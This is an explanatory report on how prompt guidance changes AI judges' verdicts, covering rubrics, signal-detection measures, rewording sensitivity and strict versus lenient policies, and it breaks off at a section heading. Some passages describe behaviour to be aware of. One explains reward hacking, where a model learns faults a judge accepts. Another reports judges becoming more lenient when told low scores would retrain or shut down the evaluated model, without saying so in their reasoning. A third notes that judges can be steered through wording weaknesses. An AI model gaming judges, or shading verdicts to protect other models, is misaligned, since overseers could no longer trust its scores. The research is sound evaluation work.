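# How Instructions Given to AI Judges Change Their Verdicts

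## What is an AI judge, and when is a changed verdict a better one?

An AI judge is a large language model that assesses the output of another model or a person. A developer gives it a question and an answer, or sometimes the transcript of a long task, and it returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Developers adopted this practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", because models produce text far faster than people can read it. Older automatic measures, which count wording shared with a reference text, also work poorly on questions with many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

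Besides asking an AI judge for a verdict, developers add written criteria, lists of yes-or-no items, a correct answer for comparison, or an instruction to look for faults first. In this report, "guidance" means any such addition to the prompt. Guidance clearly changes verdicts, but it is harder to tell whether it improves them. A judge that rejects more bad answers may also reject more good ones, and several common measures of quality do not distinguish between the two kinds of rejection.

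### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmark scores are sums of a judge's verdicts. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is typical. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a program adds up the points of every criterion that the response meets, divides by the total of the positive points, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The judge only decides which criteria the response meets, but judges can differ in how strictly they do this. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, applied the same fixed criteria with three different judge models. Scores were highest under CompassJudger-2-32B, lower under Llama-3.3-70B and lowest under GPT-OSS-120B, although the released models ranked in the same order under all three. A ranking can therefore stay the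 same when the judge changes, but the score itself means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning has a model produce answers and then adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

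r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, cₖ one of the criteria, wₖ its weight, and s the judge's score on that criterion. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards. If the judge accepts a certain kind of plausible-looking fault, the model can learn to produce it. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

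Safety tests also use AI judges. In Petri, a set of open-source alignment tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model (the auditor) tests another in simulated scenarios, and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic's description shows scales from 0 to 1 for concerning behaviour, sycophancy and deception. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, where the tool is now hosted, provides more than 170 starting scenarios and a consistent rubric for the judge. Most transcripts in such an audit are presumably harmless, so the few bad ones are important and easy to miss.

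### The formats, and one reply judged five ways

Zheng and colleagues described three formats, which developers can combine. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Judges also often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it can fail to separate two close answers, and its scores tend to change when the judge model does. Strictness matters less in pairwise comparison, because a judge that is harsh to both answers can still choose the better one, whereas a harsh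 judge of single answers rejects more of them.

A rubric is a set of written criteria, often with weights or a description for each score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which call for a single overall judgment; analytic rubrics, which give each quality its own score; and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no propositions. An atomic rubric is a checklist.

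An invented example shows what these additions do. A shop accepts returns of unopened headphones within 30 days and opened ones within 14. A customer who bought headphones 20 days ago and opened the box asks whether they can still return them. The shop's assistant replies: "Yes. You have 30 days to return headphones for a full refund. Just bring your receipt." The reply is polite and direct, but it is wrong because the 14-day limit for opened headphones has passed. The judge does not see the shop's policy.

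| Guidance | What the judge receives besides the question and the reply | A plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare prompt) | "Is this reply acceptable?" | Accept: it is clear and answers the question |
| Rubric | Score accuracy, helpfulness and tone from 1 to 5, with a description of each score | 4, 5 and 5: nothing in view contradicts the 30 days |
| Checklist | Does the reply answer the question? Does it give a time limit? Does it deal with the opened box? | Yes, yes, no: reject |
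| Reference answer | "No. We take back opened headphones only within 14 days." | Reject: the reply contradicts the reference |
| Critique prompt | "List any faults, then decide." | Uncertain: the judge may object that the reply ignores the opened box, or that it omits the shop's address |

A real judge might give a different verdict from the one shown in any line of this table. Still, the checklist works only because its writer anticipated the fault, and the reference answer works because it includes the relevant part of the policy. The critique prompt could lead a judge to correctly reject a reply for a bad reason, such as the complaint about the address, which could just as easily lead it to reject a correct reply.

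The wrong reply is a subtle failure, meaning a fault that matters but leaves the output fluent, plausible and seemingly complete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a real example. A system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three separate runs. When it could also see the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price range.

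### Thresholds and discrimination

A miss is a defective output that the judge accepts. A false alarm is a sound output that it rejects or flags. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", because papers differ on which outcome counts as positive. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, call an accepted wrong answer a false positive. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, use the same term for a flag on a sound output.

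Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can describe both errors at once. Suppose the judge sees some amount of apparent fault in every output. Defective outputs show more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, since some sound outputs look odd and some defective ones look fine. The judge objects whenever the apparent fault exceeds a certain level, its threshold, so a stricter judge has a lower threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie from the judge's point of view, and it doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this scheme to models that audit other models' work, and pointed out that a judge which rejects more may simply be more suspicious.

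The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas for it and for the threshold, or criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of defective outputs that the judge flags, and F is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z of one half is 0. A positive c means the judge leans toward not flagging outputs.

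Suppose one judge evaluates the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of them defective, under two prompts. Under prompt A, it flags 30 of the defective outputs and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Under prompt B, which is stricter, it flags 40 of the defective outputs and 232 of the sound ones.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Sound outputs flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 232 of 950 (24.4%) |
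| Accuracy | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | about 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| d′ | about 1.53 | about 1.53 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.07 |

For prompt A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, a distance of 1.53. For prompt B, the values are 0.84 and −0.69, and the distance is again 1.53. The judge therefore tells good outputs from bad equally well under both prompts. It catches ten more defects under prompt B only because its threshold moved. It would have flagged many of the same outputs if the developer had used prompt A to get a score and lowered the cut-off. With a prompt that improved its ability to tell good from bad, the judge would catch 40 defects while false alarms stayed at 95, which gives a d′ of about 2.12.

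A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. Prompt B finds ten more defects but raises 137 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra defect. That may be well worth it in a check for dangerous behaviour, but probably not for a team with one person to read the flags. The choice depends on how much harm a missed defect would do, which can't be learned by measuring the judge alone.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that accepted everything would score 95% on these outputs, higher than the judge scores with either prompt. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of defective outputs flagged and the share of sound outputs accepted. Blind guessing scores 0.5 on this measure however rare the defects are. Balanced accuracy carries the same information as Youden's J, which is H − F. *What Do LLM Judges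 Actually Verify?* (2026) uses that difference to measure discrimination, with false alarms taken from matched sound cases.

Collot and colleagues also explain why H − F matters when comparing models. If one model's true defect rate is 5% and another's is 10%, a judge under prompt A reports 12.5% and 15%. The real gap of 5 points is multiplied by H − F, here 0.5, and shrinks to 2.5. In one of their real cases, a safety test in which 8.3% of responses were violations, one judge caught 76% of violations and passed 85% of acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The judge that missed more violations had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

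Balanced accuracy also has a weakness. In the table, it rose from 0.75 to 0.78 although d′ did not change. This happened because, for a given d′, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold is midway between the two groups, and prompt B happens to bring the judge close to that point. A small gain in balanced accuracy therefore does not prove that guidance improved a judge's discrimination. Balanced accuracy also hides the direction of the errors. Dong and colleagues compared two models on deciding when to call a software tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Reporting H and F avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the other measures.

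The simple formula for d′ assumes that apparent fault varies equally within the defective and the sound groups, which may not hold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that drops this assumption, and notes that confidence ratings reveal a judge's behaviour at several thresholds in a single run. Calibration, meaning how well the stated confidence matches how often the judge is right, is a separate question. Small samples are a more common problem. With only 50 defective outputs, each d′ in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so a test of this size could easily miss a modest real improvement or report one that isn't there.

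### Why rare failures make false alarms expensive

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the judge and how common defects are. Under prompt A, 24% of flags are correct when one output in 20 is defective. With the same judge and prompt, that share would rise to 86% if half the outputs were defective and fall to about 3% if one in 200 were. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of failures than real use does, so a judge whose flags are mostly correct on a test set can produce mostly false alarms in real use.

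When defects are rare, most of the flags raised by even a good judge can be wrong. If 100 of 100,000 outputs have defects, a judge that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 1,099 flags, of which 999 are false alarms.

Rohlfs and colleagues ran into this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that their judges had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. On a test set of 2,482 cases, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, or 0.6%. The team then chose a judge model for each type of failure, softened many of the rubrics, and ran most of the judges several times, flagging an output only when it failed every run. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct.

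To check that the judges still caught real failures, the team kept a set of 570 synthetic ones, and the new configurations caught them all. But every case in the set was an unambiguous violation, because the reviewers had dropped the borderline ones. The result is good evidence that a more lenient judge still catches gross failures, but it doesn't show how many subtle ones the judge now misses in exchange for raising fewer flags.

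### Agreement with people

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. Raw agreement has the same flaw as accuracy, so many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance given how often each side flags. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If human labels mark the 50 defects in the example, kappa is 0.29 under prompt A and 0.18 under prompt B. If half the outputs were defective, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.50 under A and 0.56 under B, reversing the order. Kappa can fall to zero when defects are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one judge on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly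 ever occurred, despite high raw agreement.

Interpreting a judge's kappa also requires knowing how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges' kappas with those between pairs of its human annotators. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the best judge had a lower kappa than people on one dataset (0.753 against 0.920) and a higher one on another (0.620 against 0.562).

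None of these figures measures well how a judge handles subtle failures, because such failures are too few to affect the total much. Suppose ten of the 50 defects in the example are subtle. A judge that missed all ten but got everything else right would still agree with the human labels 99% of the time. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) observe in *Catching One in Five* that researchers almost always report a judge's reliability as agreement with human ratings, and seldom as the share of real defects it catches.

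*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set that deliberately includes subtle failures. It has 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not, and 319 of the pairs are designed to mislead judges. In many of those, the bad answer is a polished response, often from a stronger model, to a slightly different instruction. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample, so the right choice is rarely a matter of taste. With a bare prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. LLMBar also showed a gap between weak and strong judges, which had performed much alike on older test sets.

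Judges have improved since then. The best one that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 90% on all of LLMBar, although the smallest scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Because judges compare two answers at a time, these scores reflect discrimination, and strictness has little effect on them. They do not show whether a judge would object to the polished, wrong answer if it saw that answer alone.

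## How far do verdicts move when instructions are reworded, lengthened or made stricter?

A judge should return the same verdict under two instructions that mean the same thing, and some verdicts should change if one instruction is stricter. Judges behave roughly this way. In most tests, rewording changes a few verdicts in a hundred, while an openly stricter or more lenient policy can change more than half. The effects of added length and detail are harder to interpret, because a longer prompt usually also changes what the judge looks for.

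### Rewording that keeps the meaning

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items that already had human labels. Each judge assessed every item under two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The four tasks were deciding whether a statement is true, scoring the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses.

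Simply counting the verdicts that changed would exaggerate the effect of wording, because a judge sometimes changes its verdict when it receives the identical prompt again. The researchers therefore also repeated prompts unchanged, and measured the difference:

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two runs give the same verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 79.2% of summaries the same coherence score under two wordings of the prompt, and 99.8% the same score when the prompt did not change. The difference, ΔJSS, is −0.206, so rewording the prompt changed about 21 more scores in every 100 than repeating it did.

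| Task | Verdict | Judges counted | Mean ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Score from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Truth of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

The loss on coherence is three times the next largest, and most of the gap comes from its five-point scale. A borderline item can cross any of four boundaries on that scale, but only one on a yes-or-no question. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss on coherence shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest of the four, though a different cut-off would have given a different figure. Most of the disagreements moved the score by only one point. A developer who uses a five-point scale should still expect the larger loss, since a one-point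 move changes the outcome whenever it crosses a pass mark.

The yes-or-no and A-or-B results are less certain than they appear in the table. Models from one company share training data and methods, so the results from seven judges made by the same company are not independent. The researchers considered losses below 0.02 unimportant, and after allowing for this shared background, they could show a loss above that level only for coherence and truth. Larger models were not reliably steadier. In one family, the losses on relevance were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 for models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

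Subtracting the repeat runs understates sensitivity to wording when a judge's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to a borderline question 70% of the time under one wording and 30% of the time under another. Two runs with the same wording agree 58% of the time, and two runs with different wordings agree 42% of the time. The measured loss is only 0.16, although the judge's leaning has reversed. If the judge had always answered "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second, the loss would be 1. The researchers therefore set aside the 11 results, out of 98, in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

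When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in an agent harness, software that fed it items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording also fell, from 0.206 to 0.124, because the judge had become noisier. A developer who wants to know how sensitive a judge is to rewording therefore has to test it in the setting where it will run.

The study included no OpenAI judges, and no one independent of the study checked that the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgment. If some pairs differ slightly in meaning, part of the measured loss comes from judges responding reasonably to a different question.

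In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to ten questions. Each model judged each pair 20 times under each of two prompts. The answer that won the majority differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question.

Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, so the result shows what can happen in close cases but is a poor guide to how often ordinary verdicts change. The judges scored the answers 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average across the full set of 29 questions. Even with an identical prompt, 13.6% of single verdicts went against the majority. The majority verdict from 20 runs matched the majority verdict from 50 about 97% of the time, so chance probably accounts for one or two of the five changes. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than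 the wording.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found more stable verdicts in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Their judge, Qwen3.5-397B, read conversations about contested topics and decided whether the assistant ended up agreeing, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. When they changed the output format and told the judge to give its evidence and reasons before the verdict, it returned the same verdict in 275 of 299 conversations (92%). They did not rerun the original prompt, so some of the 24 changes may be noise. Different judge models given the same prompt agreed with one another only 78% to 90% of the time, so the choice of model mattered more than the layout of the prompt.

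### Why a stable judge may still be wrong

None of these figures measures accuracy. In *JudgeSense*, a judge that gave every summary a 4 would be perfectly stable and would match the human score about 35% of the time. The best of the 25 judges matched the human score 45% of the time. An earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, always put the correct candidate first when a judge chose between two. Most judges had a perfect stability score on that version, but a judge could get the same score by always answering "A".

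A changed verdict can also be an improvement. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, describe an AI agent that correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, then called it safe when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. They present this change as a failure of the judge, and it is one, since the policy meant the same thing both times, but by their account the original verdict was wrong and the new one was correct.

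A stability score doesn't show which way verdicts move. If a new wording turns ten acceptances into rejections and ten rejections into acceptances, the pass rate stays the same, although the judge is unreliable on individual items. If all twenty changes are from acceptance to rejection, the wording has made the judge stricter, and every system it scores will look worse.

### Longer and more detailed prompts

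Vaugrante and Hagendorff, at the University of Stuttgart, recorded the direction of the judges' errors. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Ten models of varying capability then judged whether each answer was correct, with access to the verified answer.

The shortest prompt only stated the task. The middle one added fuller instructions and four examples. The longest had a five-step procedure, 14 examples, and rules on matters such as units and equivalent forms of an answer. The researchers also tested two settings for how much each model reasoned before its verdict, which made 60 designs in all.

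Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. The type of error did. Under the shortest prompt 81.3% of the judges' errors were misses, and under the longest 52.4% were. The error totals in the study allow a fuller comparison, with 12,000 verdicts for each prompt:

| | Shortest prompt | Middle prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Share of errors that are misses | 81.3% | 73.3% | 52.4% |
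| Misses | about 330 | about 283 | about 249 |
| False alarms | about 76 | about 103 | about 226 |

The longest prompt prevented about 81 misses but added about 150 false alarms. This looks mostly like the effect of a lower threshold. If half of Gemini's answers were wrong, d′ (a measure of discrimination) would be about 3.8 under the first two prompts and 3.5 under the longest. Assuming 40% or 60% instead gives nearly the same values. These estimates are rough because they pool ten different judges, but they provide no evidence that the added detail made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

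The effect also varied widely between models, which the pooled figures don't show. The longest prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's false alarms from 4 to 54 and its misses from 19 to 22. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms from 9 to 56 and left its misses at 22. These two judges became much harsher without catching any more wrong answers, and they account for about two-thirds of the extra false alarms. The other eight did better, with a combined 84 fewer misses and 53 more false alarms, and their estimated d′ was almost unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient judge, had 13 fewer misses and no more false alarms.

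DeepSeek V4 Pro's results also show why the share of errors that are misses is a risky measure of leniency. The judge let slightly more wrong answers through, yet the share fell from 82.6% to 28.9%, only because false alarms increased so much.

The longest prompt also changed the grading criteria by telling judges to check the reasoning even when the final answer matched the verified one. An answer with the right result but a faulty derivation could therefore pass under the shortest prompt and correctly fail under the longest. We can't tell from the study how much of the added strictness came from this instruction rather than the other details.

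Some of the 150 extra false alarms may have been valid objections, because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an item. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. A judge that followed the longest prompt and rejected an answer for bad reasoning would often have been in the minority, so its verdict would have counted as a false alarm. About 125 of the extra false alarms came from items on which nearly all the designs agreed.

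On the 47 items that people resolved, accuracy was 66.3% with the longest prompt and 61.8% with the shortest. Misses fell from about 297 to 229, while false alarms rose from about 62 to 87. These were the hardest items to judge, so this is the study's most encouraging result for detailed prompts. But if most of the 47 answers were wrong, any judge that rejected more answers would have gained accuracy, even if it had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

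All these judges were given the verified answer, which made much of their work comparison. Without it, they would have had to find the errors themselves, and the 96.5% accuracy and the effect of the longer prompt may not carry over to that harder task.

Reducing the reasoning before the verdict had less effect than changing the prompt, and barely altered accuracy or the balance of errors. Switching models affected that balance more than changing the prompt did. Misses made up 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient partly because the answers came from another Google model.

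### Where detail did improve agreement

In a second experiment, the same ten models rated how toxic 521 sentences were, and the researchers compared the ratings with the average from 15 people per sentence. More detailed prompts brought the models closer to the human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. The average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. In a similar task, rating how positive or negative a sentence is, agreement was already 0.963 with the shortest prompt, and more detail made no real difference.

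Much of the improvement on toxicity came from clarifying one badly chosen scale, which ran from −3 to 3 and was used in some of the designs. Judges given this scale overestimated how toxic sentences were, probably because 0 looks like "neutral" but was supposed to mean "moderately toxic". The longest prompt corrected this by describing every point on the scale. Average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points as prompts grew longer, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 when designs with that scale were excluded.

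The longer prompts also contained example sentences with scores that reflected the human ratings. From these, the judge could learn how people apply a subjective toxicity scale, which it could not have worked out from the task alone. This plausibly explains why detail improved agreement on toxicity. In the question-answering test, the judge already had the most useful information, the correct answer, whichever prompt it received.

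### Strict and lenient policies

Weng and colleagues tested AI judges that read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. In one test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict version might say "must not" and count any violation, while the lenient one might say "should avoid" and count only clear and significant violations. In the other test, they kept the policy's meaning but changed the sentence structure, the vocabulary or the position of the exceptions. Three people checked each of these rewrites and had to agree that it preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and risk tolerance.

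For equivalent rewrites, the table shows how many more verdicts changed than on identical reruns. A negative figure means that fewer changed.

| Judge | Changed from strict to lenient policy | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites, average | Extra changes from the most disruptive type of rewrite | Changed on identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
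| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

Switching to a lenient policy had a large effect. It changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. Instructions about strictness therefore reliably move a judge's threshold, at least towards leniency.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, a real change in strictness altered 32% to 71% of verdicts, while no type of equivalent rewrite added more than 10.4%. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. The closest case is Gemini-3-Flash, which after a rewrite often returned output that the researchers' program couldn't read. Counting every such failure as a changed verdict raises its average from 7.6% to 26.6%, still below the 35.0% for the lenient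 policy.

The researchers reasonably say that cosmetic changes to a policy should not affect verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the five judges. Between 18% and 43% of all verdict changes in the rewriting tests came from rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, on clear cases where verdicts should rarely change. Even adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the details made the policy look more official. An editor who knows of such weaknesses could use them to deliberately steer a judge's preferences.

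Softer wording alone does not produce the large shift. When the researchers changed only the force of the rules, for example from "must not" to "should avoid", the share of verdicts that changed was between 2.5 percentage points below and 6.1 points above the repeat-run rate. The full lenient policy also told the judge how serious a violation had to be, which probably caused most of the shift.

A large shift may also be inappropriate. Human annotators labelled every case in the main test set by both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed in only about 10% of cases. Weng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their sample from that 10%, so ordinary cases would probably produce fewer changes. If the 200 cases in the strict and lenient test kept that balance, people would have changed their verdict on about 100 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the instruction to be lenient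 but changed its verdict on 141, so at least 41 of its changes would be on cases where the human label was the same by either standard.

The results also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the least steady under a second. A judge that handles one set of instructions consistently may not do so with another.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

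A judge's threshold can also move when the prompt doesn't mention strictness. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about consequences to a judge's instructions and kept the responses and the rest of the prompt the same. They told the judge that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

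The effect was clearest on subtly harmful responses, such as one that explains, as general knowledge and without a safety warning, which household chemicals react together. The table shows how many of these responses each judge flagged as unsafe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Each cell is based on about 150 responses.

| Judge | No consequence stated | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
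|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

Every stated consequence made every judge more lenient on these responses. Mentioning deployment produced the largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, although the researchers had expected it to make judges stricter because a mistake would then affect millions of people.

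Some of that drop may be chance, because DeepSeek-R1-32B ran with a setting that adds randomness to its output, and the main comparison has no repeat runs to show how much its verdicts vary anyway. The other two judges ran without that randomness, so their drops of 4 to 7 points are more convincing, though each amounts to only 6 to 11 responses out of 150. Across all the tests, Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that number includes comparisons in which nothing changed, and many of the comparisons share the same responses and judges. The consistent direction is good evidence of some leniency, though weaker than their significance test implies.

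The judges also raised fewer false alarms. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that low scores would lead to retraining, it flagged 7.3% of sound responses, down from 10.0%. Its d′, a measure of how well it told subtly harmful responses from sound ones, stayed at about 1.0. DeepSeek-R1-32B's stayed at about 0.9, and DeepSeek-V3's went from about 0.8 to 0.7, well within the margin of error. The threat of retraining therefore seems to have raised the judges' thresholds for flagging a response without much changing their ability to tell harmful responses from sound ones.

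Someone reading a judge's reasoning would probably not learn that the stated consequences had made it more lenient. DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences, though the search could have missed indirect references. Comparing verdicts with and without the sentence does reveal the effect. All three judges are older open models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

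### Prompts softened to cut false alarms

Reviewers at MagicSchool, the education company, faced thousands of false alarms. To make its judges more lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues added standard blocks of text to 17 of its 21 rubrics. One block told the judge to pass a response if the supposed violation was a matter of opinion. Another told it to fail a response only if the problem dominated the response, so a single instance was no longer enough. They also rewrote long lists of faults, any one of which could trigger a failure, so that the judge considered the response as a whole.

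The flag rate for shallow answers changed the most. The judge flagged 54.7% of the company's 2,482 test cases before the changes and 0.12% after. It still caught all 29 blatantly shallow answers in the company's synthetic check set. The cases it stopped flagging almost certainly include many that nobody would have wanted to review, and perhaps some answers that were shallow in a less obvious way.

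The softer rubric was only part of the cause. The judge for shallow answers now also had to fail a response in five separate runs before anyone saw the flag, which alone would remove many borderline cases.

Better-suited judge models, rather than the new wording, probably explain most of the additional failures the company found. Across all the rubrics, confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43 even though there were far fewer flags. Raising a threshold removes flags and cannot by itself find new failures. Thirty of the 43 were malformed or cut-off responses, and the company had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the judge for both problems. It left the rubric for malformed responses unchanged and ran that judge only once per response, so the new model is the likely reason that the judge found more of them. The softened wording and repeated runs probably explain most of the fall in false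 alarms.

The company also saw the share of responses that passed its factual-accuracy judge fall from 97% to 11% in a single day, when a vendor upgraded the model behind the judge. An investigation found that the responses had not become less accurate. A prompt that makes one model suitably strict can make its successor reject nearly everything, so developers need to measure misses and false alarms again whenever the judge model changes.

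## Do rubrics make verdicts more accurate, and do judges apply them?

A judge with a rubric can give a wrong verdict because the rubric states the wrong criteria or because the judge misapplies the right ones. For example, the shop assistant's wrong reply about opened headphones would pass the criterion "Does the reply give a time limit?" even if the judge applied it correctly. The criterion "Does the reply apply the 14-day limit for opened headphones?" would catch the error, unless the judge counted any time limit as close enough. Rewriting the rubric fixes wrong criteria but may not stop the judge from misapplying the right ones.

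### Early tests of rules and detailed criteria

Zeng and colleagues, who built LLMBar in 2023, also tested prompts meant to help judges with its misleading pairs. One prompt added general rules, chiefly that following the instruction matters more than qualities such as detail or helpfulness. GPT-4's accuracy on these pairs rose from 73% to about 81%. Another prompt kept the rules and had the model write its own criteria for the instruction before judging, which brought accuracy to about 82%. The judge was choosing between two answers, so greater strictness can't explain the gain. But the rules helped partly by defining "better" as the benchmark's makers did. A polished answer to a slightly different instruction is better by some standards, which the rules excluded.

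Murugadoss and colleagues (2024) tested how closely judges follow evaluation instructions by giving them prompts of increasing detail, up to a full rubric, and comparing their scores with human ratings. The detailed criteria did little to improve agreement. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, state the result more strongly, saying that the best judges did better with no instructions or rubric.

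Alloula and colleagues found something similar when they asked 13 judges to sort user requests into safe and unsafe. Giving the judges a written safety policy changed their average accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The researchers attribute this to the policy's similarity to those that AI companies already train their models to follow. Criteria such as clarity and coherence are probably redundant too, since a capable model applies them without being told.

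### Criteria for one task

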